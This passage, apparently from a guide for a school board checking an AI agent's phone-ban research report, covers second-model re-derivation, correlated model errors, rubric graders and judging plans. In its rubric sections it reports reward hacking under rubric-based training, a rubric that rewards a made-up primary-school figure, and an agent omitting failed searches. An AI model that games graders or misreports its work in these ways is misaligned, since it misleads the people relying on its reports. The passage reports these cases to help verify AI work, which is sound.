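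Finally, the board can ask the agent for a list of what it didn't search. The list should cover databases, languages, dates, pages that failed to open, and kinds of source such as theses and government reports. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) observes that users otherwise have little or no insight into how an AI tool chooses the papers it treats as relevant. Large totals can hide these limits. In one run that Fei and colleagues examined, an agent gathered 8,729 works for a "systematic review". Fewer than half came with an abstract, so it screened most on their titles alone, and 41 of its attempts to open pages failed. The board should compare the agent's list with the search log, because the agent may not mention a search that failed.

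### Would the missing studies change the answer?

A report can omit many studies and still reach the right conclusion. For *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (2019), Marshall, Marshall and colleagues recalculated the main result of 2,512 medical reviews after removing every study that PubMed doesn't list, which was 11% of the studies. The result changed by less than 5% in 81% of the reviews. In about 10%, it changed by at least 20% or couldn't be calculated because no usable data remained.

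Removing the studies didn't shift the results consistently in either direction. An agent's omissions may well bias them, if its early findings steer its later searches. *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* argues that, for a question about whether something works, a large enough unbiased sample of the studies may be better than trying to find them all. It also warns that a single missing study can change a review's conclusion.

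The board can work out how much its answer depends on studies that might be missing. After the correction to the spreadsheet, the five effects in the phone-ban report add up to 0.30 and average 0.06. One missing study would need an effect of −0.30 to bring the average down to zero, which is far from anything the five studies found. Five missing studies that found no effect would halve it to 0.03. The average will probably hold up if the board's tests suggest that one or two studies are missing, but if they suggest five or more, the board needs a fuller search before it votes.

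## Does a second model's independent attempt confirm the work?

The school board can also give its question to a second model, without showing it the first report, and see whether it reaches the same answer. This is called a re-derivation, and it differs from a review, in which the second model reads the report and looks for faults.

| | Re-derivation | Review |
|---|---|---|
| What the second model receives | The question | The question, the report and its sources |
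| What it can reveal | A different answer, a missed study, or a choice that the first agent didn't mention | A wrong sum, a contradiction, or a citation that doesn't support its sentence |
| What it tends to miss | Errors in claims that the second attempt never makes | Anything that the report leaves out |
| Main risk | Both models make the same mistake | The report persuades the reviewer |

Greenblatt's AI reviewers sometimes believed misleading write-ups. A second model that attempts the task without seeing the write-up can't be misled by it. But its attempt leaves most of the phone-ban report's 120 claims untested, because the second model will write about other things.

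### How to run a second attempt

The board first has to specify the question and the quantity it wants. "Do phone bans improve results?" is too loose, because two agents could answer it for different pupils, bans or tests. The board should instead ask for the average effect of a whole-day ban on all pupils' test scores, in standard deviations, from studies that compare the same schools before and after a ban. It should also decide in advance how close two answers have to be to count as agreeing.

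Next, the board has to hide the first answer. It should start a new conversation, turn off any memory of earlier ones, and keep the first report out of the second agent's folders. The request shouldn't mention the result the board expects.

The board can then compare the two agents' conclusions claim by claim, starting with those the recommendation depends on. Comparing the lists of sources is much less useful, since even two runs of the same agent can cite almost entirely different pages. If the second agent finds its own studies, the comparison tests the search as well as the reading and the arithmetic. Giving it the same five studies as the first agent leaves the search untested but makes any disagreement easier to trace.

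Systematic reviewers use the narrower version when they extract data. Two people fill in the same table separately and then compare their entries. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* tested a model as one of the two extractors. The model agreed with human reviewers on 92.4% of the data, and 5.2% of what it extracted was wrong.

Finally, someone has to check each disagreement against the sources. A second agent that read all five phone-ban studies correctly would get an average effect of 0.06 instead of the first agent's 0.08. The board could then compare the two tables, see that they differ in one row, and open that study. It shouldn't ask the agents to debate until one gives in, because the answer is in the study.

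### What agreement is worth

Suppose two models each get 20% of claims wrong, they err independently, and each wrong answer is equally likely to be any of ten values. Both models are right on 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of claims. Both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, and they give the same wrong answer on a tenth of those, or 0.4% of all claims. They therefore agree on 64.4% of claims, and about 0.6% of those agreements (0.4/64.4) are wrong.

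Now suppose the second model errs on 60% of the claims the first gets wrong, and that when both err, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The first 60% is an assumption, and the second comes from a study of real models. Both models are then wrong on 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%, of claims, and give the same wrong answer on 7.2% of claims. Both are right on 72%.

| | Both right | Same wrong answer | Agreements that are wrong |
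|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 64% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Correlated errors | 72% | 7.2% | 9.1% |

Correlated errors make the models agree more often and make their agreement weaker evidence that a claim is correct. Agreement still lowers the chance that a claim is wrong from 20% to about 9%, which is useful but far from confirmation. If each model errs on only 5% of claims, a more realistic rate for a research report, agreement lowers the chance from 5% to about 2% under the same assumptions.

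The calculation also shows why disagreements need to be checked against the sources. With correlated errors, the models disagree on 20.8% of claims. In nearly a quarter of those cases both models are wrong, so the board would end up with an error even if it chose the answer that seemed better.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a second collection, with 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. The second collection is closer to the example with ten wrong values, and at its 42% rate, about 6.6% of agreements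 would be wrong instead of 9.1%.

Using a model from another company helped only a little. Pairs of models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often than other pairs, but only by about 2 percentage points in the first collection and 7 in the second. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so the most accurate second model available may be among the least independent of the first.

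*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) provides a rough check on the assumed 60%. It tested models on picking the better of two answers and found that errors by leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42. If two models each err 20% of the time, that correlation means the second errs in about 54% of the cases where the first does (0.2 + 0.42 × 0.8). The assumption is therefore plausible, although judging two answers is a different task from researching a question.

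Adding more models of the same kind provides little independent confirmation. Six leading judges with an average correlation of 0.44 were equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones (6 / (1 + 5 × 0.44)). In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority didn't always choose that answer.

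Models' errors are also correlated when they estimate open-ended quantities. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of unknown quantities, and their errors had a correlation of about 0.65 after adjustments for extreme values. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. An education researcher's estimate of the effect of phone bans, made before reading the report, could therefore be more useful to the board than a third model's.

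Asking the same model again is even weaker evidence. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Newer models get fewer of these questions wrong, but repeating a question only shows whether a model answers it consistently.

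### Choosing the second model

Pairing a leading model with a weaker open one gives more independent evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of such pairs. But a weaker model makes more mistakes, so the board would spend more time on disagreements in which the leading model was right.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) looks for a way to identify independent pairs of models without an answer key. The researchers collected 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts and measured how much two models' text had in common by compressing it together, after adjusting for how often each character appeared. On separate tests, the pairs whose text differed most had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs whose text differed least. Comparing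 the meaning of the answers did not separate the pairs in this way. The researchers have not yet tested whether choosing models by this measure makes a team of them more accurate.

A second model can also flag errors without doing the work again. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question and a second model read the answer, then calculated how likely the second model would have been to write the same words. In their example, the first model wrongly dated the United States' entry into the Second World War to 1942, and the second gave that year a low probability.

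The method's score is how often it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the second model's surprise scored 0.73 and the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.59. A second model of about the same size worked well if it came from a different family. But these were small models giving short answers, and the method needs access to a model's probabilities, which many products don't provide.

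### Twenty-seven programs written separately

Programmers also faced the problem of shared errors. In the 1970s, software engineers proposed having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote on every output. They argued that different teams would make different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this idea. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 tests. They then ran a million more tests and compared each program's output with that of a trusted version.

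Twenty-three of the 27 programs passed more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 tests, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the specification required a check on whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear about this and the geometry was easy to get wrong. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

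Some supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson had tested a single problem, and they wrote that the method might still be useful but would be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. The agents, which used models from several companies, produced 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common fault appeared across companies and languages. Many agents used the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses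 them, which the specification called for and which can be smaller.

Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 of the million tests and a group of three failed 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, and the worst group failed 419. A vote can correct a mistake that only one program makes, but not a mistake that two of the three share.

The phone-ban studies could mislead two agents in a similar way. If the study the first agent misread gives the 0.14 for low-achieving pupils in its abstract and the 0.04 for all pupils only in a table near the end, both agents might use 0.14 and agree on an average of 0.08. So even if the agents agree, the board should read the hardest sources itself.

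### When two different answers can both be right

Two models can disagree without either being wrong. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents run thousands of analyses across three datasets, each with a hypothesis to test and a defined quantity to estimate. The hypotheses were that soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin, that AI assistance makes programmers slower, and that people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology. The agents ran on four models and chose how to clean the data, which factors to adjust for, and which statistical method to use.

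A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected those with serious faults, such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity. Of the 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. The runs that passed still reached conflicting conclusions. On the television question, some found a positive effect and others a negative one.

Human experts differ in a similar way. In an earlier study that Bertran and colleagues cite, 29 teams analysed the soccer data; 20 found significant evidence of bias and 9 did not. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the teams' estimates ranged from an odds ratio of 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for players with dark skin) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds).

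Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions. They told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and explicitly encouraged others to search through analyses until they found support for it. Runs with the second instruction supported the hypothesis more often, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question. Just describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest encouragement and 23% of those with neutral instructions, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. If the board asks one agent for "evidence that phone bans work" and another for a neutral assessment, a disagreement between them may reflect only the wording.

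In a further test, the researchers gave the agents one human team's written method for the soccer data, and the new estimates clustered around that team's result. This shows how much of the variation can come from choices that the question leaves open. When two agents disagree, the board can give both the same written method and ask them to start again. If the answers converge, the original question was probably underspecified. If they don't, one of the agents may have made a mistake, or the method may still leave some choices open.

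In the phone-ban example, a second agent might weight the studies by pupils and report 0.03 instead of 0.06, and both figures would be correct. Equal weights give the effect in a typical study, while weighting by pupils gives the effect on a typical pupil in the five studies. The board has to decide which it wants to know, and the sources don't contain the answer. If it has no strong view, it can report both figures and ask whether a ban would be worthwhile at 0.03.

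Such choices may be hard to find. Balaji and colleagues built software that extracts the choices from each analysis and groups the alternatives. It also finds "silent" decisions, which appear in an agent's code but not in its write-up. The board should therefore compare the two agents' spreadsheets or code as well as their explanations.

An agent can also appear to confirm a result without analysing anything. In pilot runs, some of Bertran and colleagues' agents recalled the soccer study's published findings instead of working from the data. Two agents asked about phone bans could likewise both repeat a well-known review from their training data. The board should ask the second agent for its working, and count the agreement only if the answer follows from it.

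### Using the second model as a reviewer

Review by a second model takes less work than a new attempt, and it can cover the whole report. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared review by a second model with a second review by the model that had written the work. Claude Opus 4.6 had written ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Each contained five planted errors, such as a false fact or a contradiction, making 150 in all. In the main comparison, the reviewers were Opus 4.6 in a new conversation and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and both saw only the finished work.

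| Reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| One by Opus 4.6 | 56 (37.3%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 (42.7%) |
| Two by Opus 4.6 | 64 (42.7%) |
| One by each model | 85 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair found 21 more errors than two reviews by Opus 4.6, but GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces of work where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a more capable one.

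The 56.7% was also the best result among several combinations of runs. Across these combinations, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Opus 4.6 reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. A program matched review comments to errors by location and keywords, and nobody checked the matches by hand. A comment on the right line could therefore count as a match even if it missed the actual error. The program may also have undercounted Opus 4.6's findings, because 20 of that model's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English and the keywords were in Korean.

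Other results from the experiment are useful to the board, though most are only descriptive. Reviewer models from other companies did better than Opus 4.6 on the tutorials, but Opus 4.6 did better on the code. A small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better at reviewing than the model that had written the work. Opus 4.6 did significantly worse when it reviewed its work twice in the same conversation than when it reviewed it once in a new one.

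Song also tested the reviewers on 12 news articles, which are closer to a research report. GPT-5.4 found 76.7% of the errors, and adding Opus 4.6's findings raised this to 86.0%. But the combined figure came from six reviews per article and GPT-5.4's from only three, so some of the gain may have come from the extra reviews.

A second model can raise false alarms about things it has never encountered. About 9% of the false alarms from the other companies' models came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Most of these were claims that real features of the writer's tools did not exist. If a reviewer tells the board that a recent study is invented, someone should search for the study before deleting it.

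In the main comparison, 65 of the 150 errors were found by neither reviewer. One reviewer found 56 errors and the other found 64, with 35 found by both. The capture-recapture formula, which uses this overlap to estimate the total, gives 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102. That is 48 too few, because the reviewers tended to find the same errors. If two reviews of the phone-ban report list mostly the same faults, many others may remain.

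## Can an AI grader with a checklist decide that the work is done?

The school board can give a second model a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring the work, instead of asking it to look for faults in general. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to education and distinguish three forms. A holistic rubric produces one overall mark, an analytic rubric has separate marks for qualities such as accuracy and organisation, and an atomic rubric turns each criterion into a yes-or-no question.

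Yes-or-no questions make a grader look at details. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models agreed with human judges less than 60% of the time when asked to give research reports a single mark. Once a model had judged a report good overall, it rarely examined the rest closely. To judge coverage, the team therefore had GPT-5 break each request into short questions, such as whether the report gives the market size for both 2024 and 2025, and experts checked the questions.

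### From criteria to a score

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity, shows how much work a careful rubric takes. Twenty-six experts, including medical professionals, lawyers and financial analysts, wrote rubrics for 100 research tasks. One expert drafted each rubric with a language model's help, usually in 45 to 60 minutes, and a second expert proposed changes. About 45% of the tasks then went back for revision because Perplexity's own agent scored above 90% on them. The finished rubrics averaged 39 criteria, about half of which were facts the report had to state correctly.

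Each criterion *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. An AI grader marks every criterion as met (*m*ᵢ = 1) or unmet (*m*ᵢ = 0) and gives a short reason. The score is the sum of all *m*ᵢ*w*ᵢ divided by the sum of the positive weights, and negative scores are raised to zero.

A short rubric for the phone-ban report might look like this.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
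| Gives the average effect on all pupils' test scores, with its unit | +10 |
| Gives the effect of a ban in primary schools | +10 |
| Describes at least one study that found no benefit | +10 |
| Discusses the limitations of the evidence | +5 |
| Recommends a policy and gives reasons | +5 |
| Makes a claim that its cited source doesn't support | −10 |

The positive weights add up to 40. If the grader marks every criterion as met except the one on primary schools, the score is (10 + 10 + 5 + 5 − 10)/40, or 50%. Without the 10-point deduction for the unsupported claim, it would be 75%.

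An agent can meet the criterion on limitations while giving the board no useful information. It would earn the five points by writing "The evidence has limitations, and results may vary between schools." A better criterion would require the agent to report how the average changes without the most favourable study. With the corrected figures, the average falls from 0.06 to 0.05.

The criterion about the average has a different weakness, because the agent's original figure of 0.08 meets it as well as the correct 0.06. *DRACO*'s experts wrote the correct facts into their criteria, but the board can't, because it commissioned the report to learn those facts. The board's grader therefore needs the spreadsheet and the studies as well as the report. Without such files, a grader can give full marks for work that never took place, as one did for the invented cross-validation of two historical texts.

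### What a model learns from its grader

Developers also use rubrics in reinforcement learning, to score a model's answers when no test can check them. The model learns to do whatever the grader credits, including what it credits by mistake. Raising the score without improving the work is called reward hacking. Reward hacking matters to the board because an agent trained this way may show the same habits when it works on the phone-ban report.

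Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured the extent of this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three models that took no part in the training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the answers with the same rubrics.

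With the weak grader, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. At regular intervals, the team measured what share of the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end.

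Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. The examples here are invented.

| Grader's mistake | Share of wrong credits | Example from a phone-ban rubric |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts part of a criterion as the whole | 36% | The criterion asks about exam results and bullying, and the report covers only exam results |
| It treats something unstated as stated | 35% | The criterion asks why the agent averaged the five studies, and the report gives only the average |
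| It accepts the general topic in place of the specific point | 29% | The criterion asks for the effect in primary schools, and the report mentions primary schools |

The board can reduce these mistakes by splitting compound criteria and making the grader quote the passage that meets each one. But better grading solves only part of the problem. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the panel of three models compared the trained model's answers with those of the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without one. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

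The rubrics are a likely cause. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for being correct or avoiding a fault. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. As training went on, the answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. These are correlations, and the judges without a rubric were also AI models, so the study doesn't prove that human readers would have preferred the original answers. My phone-ban rubric has the same imbalance, with five criteria for including something and one for a fault.

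### When the honest answer scores lower

All five studies in the phone-ban report took place in secondary schools, so the report can't give the effect in primary schools. If the checklist awards ten points for that figure, an agent would lose them by admitting the gap and earn them by making up a number.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether AI-written rubrics have this fault. The benchmark has 169 tasks in which the question demands a conclusion that the supplied documents can't support. For each task, a model wrote a rubric from the question and the documents. Claude Opus 5 then read the rubric and wrote an answer to score as high as possible, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored that answer and an honest one. The rubric failed if a further check found that Opus's answer went beyond the evidence and it had still scored at least as high as the honest one.

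One task asked for the probability, to one decimal place, that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents gave no such probability and reported no trials of whether the drug prevents infection. The rubric, written by one of Anthropic's Sonnet models, treated the lack of trials as a probability of zero and gave full credit on that point for "0.0%". An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, that the documents gave no basis for an estimate, scored 36.

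Across 150 tasks, the failure rate ranged from 8% for rubrics written by Opus 5 to 26% for those written by GPT-5.4 mini. These figures measure how easily an agent could exploit the rubrics, not how often agents do so in ordinary use. They also depend heavily on which model does the final check for unsupported claims. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, the failure rate was 33% when Opus 5 did the check, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

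Telling the rubric's author to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat. On 45 especially difficult tasks, the failure rate fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5, though only Sonnet 5's drop was too large to be easily explained by chance. Rubrics based on a prepared statement of what the evidence allowed failed on none of the 45 tasks. The board can apply this by rewriting its criterion as "gives the effect in primary schools, or says that none of the studies measured it".

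### Changing the criteria during training

If every criterion counts every time, a model can learn a trick for each one. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) therefore left out a random part of the rubric at each training step. All answers to the same question were still graded on the same criteria, so their scores remained comparable. GPT-4o mini graded answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, periodically graded answers to questions from other collections.

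When no criteria were left out, the score Sonnet gave the largest model on medical questions peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while the score GPT-4o mini gave it kept rising to 72%. Leaving out about half of the criteria raised Sonnet's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. The largest medical gain, 3 points, came with a smaller model. Leaving out 60% made the medical results slightly worse than leaving out none.

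Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the largest model still lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping the ordinary training at its peak of 67.5% would have produced a better model than continuing with dropout, but developers can't see that peak in the training score. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal in the model's own probabilities that takes less compute than the panel's grading. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In every main run, this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score.

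Dropout is less effective when some criteria are near-duplicates. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time (0.5²). Removing similar criteria as a group raises this to 50%. Doing so improved Sonnet's scores further for every model size in both subjects. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones lowered Sonnet's medical score to 27.0%, below the result with no intervention.

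The board can borrow the idea by putting its main requirements in the request but keeping a few criteria back until the report arrives.

### Do experts agree on what good writing is?

A grader can be wrong about quality only if there is a standard to compare it with, and for long texts that standard is often other readers' opinions. Experts agree well on narrow questions. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), people with doctoral-level training judged whether reports met particular criteria, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. Financial analysts in *FinResearchBench II* (2026) also agreed on most criteria.

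Agreement is less reliable when experts choose the better of two whole texts. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts compared reports on computer science. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports, and in *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 researchers compared literature reviews in their own fields.

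| Study | Question | Experts with each other | AI grader with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FinResearchBench II* | Does the report meet this criterion? | 81% | 85% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Which review is the more useful starting point? | 86% | 61% |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Which research report is better? | 58% | 68% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Which computer science report is better? | 55% | 52% |

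The studies treat ties differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Agreement also depends on which texts the experts compare. Hwang and colleagues found that experts agree less when the reports are close in quality, as those from several of their six systems were. Zhao and colleagues' collection ranged from reviews by people to reviews by much weaker models, yet experts agreed only 56% of the time on which review supported its claims better.

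Experts also want different things. In Hwang and colleagues' study, one expert mostly preferred reports that were relevant and complete, while another cared more about whether citations supported the claims. The AI grader matched experts better on questions near their field (65%) than on questions they had written about their own research (57%). The samples were small, but the results suggest that a grader's judgments are closer to a general researcher's than to a specialist's.

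AI graders sometimes agree with each other but not with experts. In Zhao and colleagues' study, experts ranked human-written reviews first among ten sources, but an AI grader ranked them eighth. Two AI graders agreed with each other on overall usefulness 75% of the time, more often than the main grader agreed with the experts. Showing the grader examples that experts had judged raised the correlation between its ranking and theirs from 0.47 to 0.79.

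The gap is wider for fiction. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) reports ratings of 100 stories written by people and 100 written by AI. Human readers rated the two groups about equally creative, at 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The AI grader gave every AI story a 5 for creativity. Its surprise ratings for the human stories were almost uncorrelated with the readers' ratings (a correlation of 0.01).

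Human readers can disagree just as sharply. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports an experiment in which trained writers preferred other trained writers' short imitations of an author to AI imitations 83% of the time. After the researchers trained a model on each author's books, the writers preferred the AI version 62% of the time. Readers with no training in writing preferred the AI version in both cases, usually because it flowed better or was easier to follow.

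Agreement isn't always low. In *RAVEL* (2026), two people with expertise in writing scored each text, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.71. But *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which collects earlier results, lists an average kappa of only 0.17 for reviewers judging manuscripts. If the board wants a rubric to cover writing quality, the board should specify the report's intended readers and give the grader examples that those readers liked and disliked.

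### What a pass is worth

Rubrics still have advantages over a quick read. The board has to decide what it needs before a fluent report can influence it, and it can apply the same criteria to the next report. Hwang and colleagues' experts took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports, while an AI grader could read all 12 pages of the phone-ban report for a few cents at the prices Yang and colleagues give for Sonnet 4.6.

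A single grader is also consistent. When *DRACO*'s grader scored the same reports five times, each system's average varied by less than half a point. Two other graders ranked the systems in the same order but gave different scores, so a pass mark of 70% means little unless the board always uses the same grader. Using several graders can show which criteria a person needs to check. In *FinResearchBench II*, three models disagreed on 616 of 4,052 judgements, and the human experts were also split on 60% of those.

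A pass shows that the grader accepted something in the report for each required item. That is usually enough for a simple criterion, such as whether the report recommends a policy. But a pass doesn't show that the average is correct, that the agent read its sources, or that the five studies were the right ones to use. The board can therefore let a grader send back a report that is missing something, but shouldn't let it decide that a report is acceptable. If the report explains that the evidence can't answer part of the question, the board should check that explanation before sending the report back.

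## How can a plan be judged before its outcome is known?

The phone-ban report ends by recommending a ban for the whole school day. The school board can compare the report's figures with existing studies, but no source can confirm that a ban will work in its own district next year. The board also can't try both options on the same pupils at the same time, so if it bans phones and results rise, it won't see what would have happened without the ban. A sensible plan can also fail through bad luck, for example if illness closes the schools just before the tests.

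### Good decisions with bad outcomes

A plan's outcome doesn't show whether the plan was good. People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with heart surgery that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from the operation. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the odds were the same. In other experiments with gambles, people also judged a choice more favorably when the rejected option turned out badly.

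*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the medical experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of a case. The gap in ratings between success and failure was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original experiment. It was still 0.64 among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

Baron and Hershey describe two situations in which outcomes are still useful evidence. If nobody recorded what the decision-maker knew, the outcome can hint at it, and the outcomes of a series of similar decisions can show whether the estimated odds were right. The board should therefore save the report, the spreadsheet and its own reasons on the day it votes, so that later reviewers can judge the decision by the information the board had.

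### Research ideas that looked better on paper

Experts can also misjudge a plan before anyone carries it out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, using ideas for research on language models. In an earlier study, reviewers had scored ideas from an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet higher than ideas from human experts. The team then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from a topic they had chosen, without saying whether a person or the agent had written it. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from the agent.

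The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
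| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower, but with 43 projects that difference could be due to chance.

The scores given on paper barely predicted the later ones. The correlation between the two overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. These samples are too small to rule out a modest link, but picking the AI ideas rated most exciting would not have helped, since the correlation for excitement was −0.32.

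Reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the experiments, they often scored an idea on the assumption that it would work, and one wrote that everything depended on how the experiments turned out. Afterwards, they had the results, and they noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and unsuitable measures that almost nobody had mentioned before. The ideas all concerned ways of prompting a model, and the agent used a model from 2024, so the gap may differ for a newer agent or for another kind of plan, such as a school policy.

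Studies from 2026 reached similar conclusions. *HindSight* had a system propose ideas using only papers published before a certain date, then looked for matches among influential papers published later. This method gives no credit to good ideas that nobody pursued. AI judges overvalued ideas that sounded novel and undervalued those that anticipated real research. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues) describes a benchmark in which agents' methods competed on hidden tests. Ratings of the methods' novelty had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how well they worked. *AI for Auto-Research* cites two further studies that found AI judges too optimistic about research proposals.

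Polished writing can hide a weak plan. In blind reviews reported by *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI proposals scored 20 points below published papers on expected success but only 4 points below on presentation. The papers had an advantage, since their authors had already carried out the work and found it worth publishing. A high rubric score can also hide a weak plan, because a grader can see that the plan includes a budget but can't tell whether the money will be enough.

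### Forecasts and advice in real markets

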